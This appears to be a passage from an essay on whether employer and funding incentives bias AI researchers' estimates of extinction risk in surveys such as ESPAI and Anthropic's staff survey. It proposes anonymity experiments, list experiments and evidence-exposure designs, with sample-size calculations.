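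Few people have a selfish reason to lie in a large anonymous survey. A researcher who answers 0% instead of 10% lowers the mean of the 1,321 answers to ESPAI's general wording by less than 0.01 points, which is too little to protect the value of anyone's shares. One answer matters more in a small survey, such as Bensinger's 2021 survey of 44 people, where an answer of 50% instead of 10% would raise the mean by 0.9 points.

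Fear of an employer's reaction is a more plausible reason to change an answer. ESPAI 2023 promised to anonymise the results but e-mailed people private links, so a cautious employee might wonder whether someone could trace the answers. In Bensinger's survey, 17 of the 44 people did not name an employer, perhaps for this reason.

A survey that Anthropic ran among 16 of its own staff shows how answers can change when an employer knows who gave them. It asked whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five people initially chose an answer higher than "unlikely", the lowest option, which was defined as a chance below 50%. After Anthropic contacted those five, nobody maintained that the model could replace an entry-level researcher in that time, though one never answered the question directly.

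METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) warns that staff may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic also told them, in the survey's title and introduction, that it would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, and Anthropic said the five had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds on reflection. But Anthropic did not question the people who gave the lowest answer, so it could not correct misunderstandings that had made their answers too low.

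### Which incentives the results fit

The equal medians for industry and academia in ESPAI give little support to the idea that company staff play down risk. Company staff could still be doing so if academics' estimates are also too low, for instance because academics want company grants. Industry researchers' answers about HLMI fit the idea better, but they were only slightly more hopeful than academics' answers.

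Safety staff could give higher estimates because they overstate risk to keep their funding, because people already worried about AI choose safety jobs, or because they know the arguments about risk. The higher estimates fit all three explanations equally well. Public warnings by frontier company staff could also come from either a wish to make AI seem powerful or sincere alarm. Company researchers' greater concern about hype in the London survey is evidence against the idea that people across industry generally exaggerate AI's power.

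Results that fit these hypotheses support them only weakly, because together the hypotheses allow almost any result. Someone who believes that company incentives distort estimates can attribute low estimates to share prices, high ones to fundraising, and average ones to a balance between the two.

Researchers need to specify the direction of the effect they expect before anyone sees the data. They might predict, for example, that frontier staff with shares will give a mean estimate at least 5 points below that of colleagues without shares. Grace and colleagues preregistered ESPAI 2023, meaning they recorded their plan in advance, and a team studying incentives could do the same.

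Simple predictions from incentives can also fail. METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work, and its own staff reported smaller increases than any other subgroup. METR's work matters more if AI is powerful, so we might have expected its staff to report larger increases. METR suspects they remembered its earlier research, which found a gap between how much people think AI helps them and how much it does. Knowledge of that gap seems to have affected their answers more than any motive to exaggerate, though the question was about productivity, not extinction.

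### Who funds and runs the surveys

Survey teams have incentives too. Open Philanthropy recommended a $345,000 grant for ESPAI in August 2023 as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI, according to Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Open Philanthropy also lists more than $1 million in general support for AI Impacts. Like many safety organisations, AI Impacts therefore depends on a funder that takes these risks seriously.

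Grace replies in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any funder. She adds that much of the survey funding went to paying respondents, which was meant to reduce participation bias, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on that and then introduce the same bias to satisfy a funder.

These are good replies to a charge of deliberate distortion. But a funder can also influence research by choosing teams that already share its view of which questions matter. Critics can check the analysis using the public data, but they can't find out how people would have answered different questions.

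Funding could still affect the employer gap if company staff recognised an organisation linked to AI safety and answered more defensively as a result. Grace tried different logos on the 2022 invitations, but she compared response rates, not risk estimates. A future survey could randomise the named sponsor and compare the answers.

Other survey teams had their own connections and outlooks. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came through the fellowship that supported it. Bensinger worked at MIRI when he surveyed safety staff, and Anthropic published Sacher and colleagues' survey of its own employees. Anthropic had a veto even over METR's outside review of its risk report, though it made no redactions. METR says it wants to limit such rights to redactions in future.

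The London team started from a different outlook from that of AI Impacts. O'Donovan and colleagues thought a few powerful voices dominated public debate about AI, and wanted to know whether researchers agreed with those voices. Responsible AI UK's summary describes many of the computer scientists who sounded the alarm as "fixated" on the existential threat. The London team asked people for their greatest worry, while AI Impacts asked for a probability of extinction. Each question suited the outlook of the team that asked it, even if everybody answered honestly.

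It would help if two teams with opposing outlooks agreed on the questions before collecting any data. They would also have to agree on what the results could prove, so that neither could switch to a different measure afterwards.

### More detailed questions about respondents

A survey could separate some of the explanations for an employer gap by asking respondents more about themselves.

| Question | What it separates | What it leaves mixed |
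|---|---|---|
| Detailed type of employer | Frontier companies from other companies, and company safety teams from safety organisations | Incentives, exposure and job selection within each type |
| Shares in AI companies | Financial interest from simply working at a company | The effect of owning shares, seniority, and optimism that leads people to keep them |
| Source of research funding | Academics with company grants from those without | The effect of a grant and the company's choice of whom to fund |
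| Access to unreleased models | Exposure from simply working at a company | Exposure and the seniority or trust that gives people access |
| Risk estimate before taking the job | Job selection from later changes | Incentives, knowledge gained at work and errors of memory |

Field and colleagues showed in their interviews that a finer classification of employers is practical, but detailed questions can also identify respondents. A company may have only one safety researcher with a particular length of service and no shares, and that person might stop answering candidly. The survey could use broad answer ranges and publish results only for groups of at least ten.

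The answers are more useful in combination. Suppose a survey found these mean risk estimates:

| | No shares | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| No access to unreleased models | 10% | 7% |
| Access to unreleased models | 16% | 13% |

In this example, people with access give estimates 6 points higher, and people with shares give estimates 3 points lower. Comparing frontier staff who have both with academics who have neither would show only a 3-point gap and hide the link between shares and lower estimates. Separating the two requires people who have one without the other, such as outside testers with access but no shares. Even then, who ends up in which job could explain part of either difference.

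Asking people to recall their views from before the job is easy but unreliable. In its survey on productivity, METR used the same wording for the past, present and future. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. Identical wording removes one source of error, but people may still remember their old views as closer to their present ones than they were. If a researcher moved from 5% to 20% after joining a safety organisation but remembers starting at 12%, the survey will record a change of 8 points instead of 15, which would lead analysts to attribute too much of the gap between employers to job selection.

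### Random assignment of anonymity

An experiment on anonymity could show whether people hide their real estimates. A random half of respondents would answer the extinction question through the usual personal link, and the rest would answer on a shared page that stored no e-mail address or personal code. Respondents would be assigned only after opening the survey, so that the promise of anonymity could not affect who opened it.

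If stronger anonymity raised company staff's estimates but left academics' unchanged, fear of identification had probably been lowering the estimates company staff reported. If it lowered safety staff's estimates, they had probably been exaggerating. Job selection, expertise and exposure could not explain either result, because the survey would assign the stronger anonymity at random within each group.

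If answers did not change, the result would be harder to interpret. Respondents might have had nothing to hide, or they might not have trusted the new promise of anonymity. The survey should therefore ask how confident they are that their employer cannot see their answers. The experiment also could not detect incentives that had changed people's private beliefs, since those people would give the same answer under any level of anonymity.

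### List experiments

A list experiment protects respondents even if someone can see their individual answers. Respondents see several statements and report only how many they agree with. A random half sees four harmless statements, and the other half sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "There is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment."

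Suppose the group shown the short list agrees with an average of 2.1 statements and the group shown the long list agrees with 2.5. The groups differ only by chance and by the extra statement, so about 40% of people agree with it. If only 30% say they agree when asked directly, about 10% of respondents are probably hiding a high estimate.

Safety staff would need a different statement, such as "The chance is below 1%", because any pressure on them would be to hide a low estimate. The harmless statements also need careful selection, because anyone who agrees with all five statements, or with none, reveals their view of the sensitive one.

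Like the experiment on anonymity, this method can distinguish what researchers say from what they believe, but it cannot separate the possible causes of their beliefs. It also measures only the share of people whose estimates are above or below a threshold, so it cannot show how much the mean estimate would change if everyone spoke freely.

### Giving every group the same evidence

Researchers could test whether missing information causes the employer gap by giving a random half of the respondents from each kind of employer the same new evidence, such as previously unpublished safety tests of a model. The rest would read something unrelated. If missing information causes the gap, it should be smaller among those who read the evidence.

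A survey could look for motivated reasoning by showing respondents one set of evidence that suggests high risk and another that suggests low risk. If company staff accepted the reassuring evidence but dismissed the worrying evidence, their responses would be consistent with their incentives. The same would be true of safety staff who did the reverse.

The analysis would have to compare changes in odds rather than percentage points, because respondents start from different estimates. If two people think that some evidence doubles the odds of extinction, one who starts at 5% should move to 9.5%, and one who starts at 30% should move to 46%. Their estimates rise by 4.5 and 16 points, although both gave the evidence the same weight. A smaller change in odds could still reflect expertise rather than incentives, because people who already know a result, or who can see flaws in it, have good reasons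 to move less.

Field's reading experiment used part of this design. It assigned texts at random and asked the same questions before and after the reading. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each of the four texts, which is too few to compare employers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people who had all heard the same talk, so it had no comparison group to show how much answers would have changed without the talk.

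### How many people a survey would need

These designs need large samples because risk estimates vary widely. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that 9% of respondents in 2022 gave at least a 50% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI, compared with 3% in 2016. Such answers increase the standard deviation, which was 23 points for ESPAI's general extinction wording in 2023.

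For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

where *s* is the standard deviation and *d* is the difference to be detected. The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

| Difference in means | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 18 points | 26 |
| 10 points | 83 |
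| 5 points | 332 |
| 3 points | 922 |

The largest survey of safety researchers, by Clarke and colleagues, had 75 respondents, far fewer than 332. Adding Bensinger's survey, the 2026 summit survey and the safety staff in Field's survey brings the total to about 185, even if nobody took part twice. These surveys also asked different questions. Even with a larger comparison group of 1,000 industry researchers, a survey would still need about 199 safety staff to detect a difference of 5 points.

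Testing whether an incentive affects two groups differently takes even more people. To test whether stronger anonymity changes company staff's estimates by 5 points more than safety staff's, a survey would need about 664 people in each of four groups, or roughly 2,650 altogether. That is nearly the size of ESPAI 2023, and half would have to be safety staff.

List experiments also need large samples. If the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of 1, detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between hidden and open agreement takes about 1,570 respondents per list. Samples of that size are feasible for AI researchers as a whole but probably not for safety staff.

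Asking the same people twice is much more efficient, because it removes most of the variation between individuals. If people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the changes is

23 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) ≈ 10.3 points

Detecting a 5-point difference between two groups' average changes would then take about 66 people in each group. If every participant read the same evidence, a survey the size of the one by Clarke and colleagues would include enough safety staff to compare them with industry researchers. If a random half of each group read something unrelated instead, the survey would need about 133 people in each of the four resulting groups, which means 266 safety staff.
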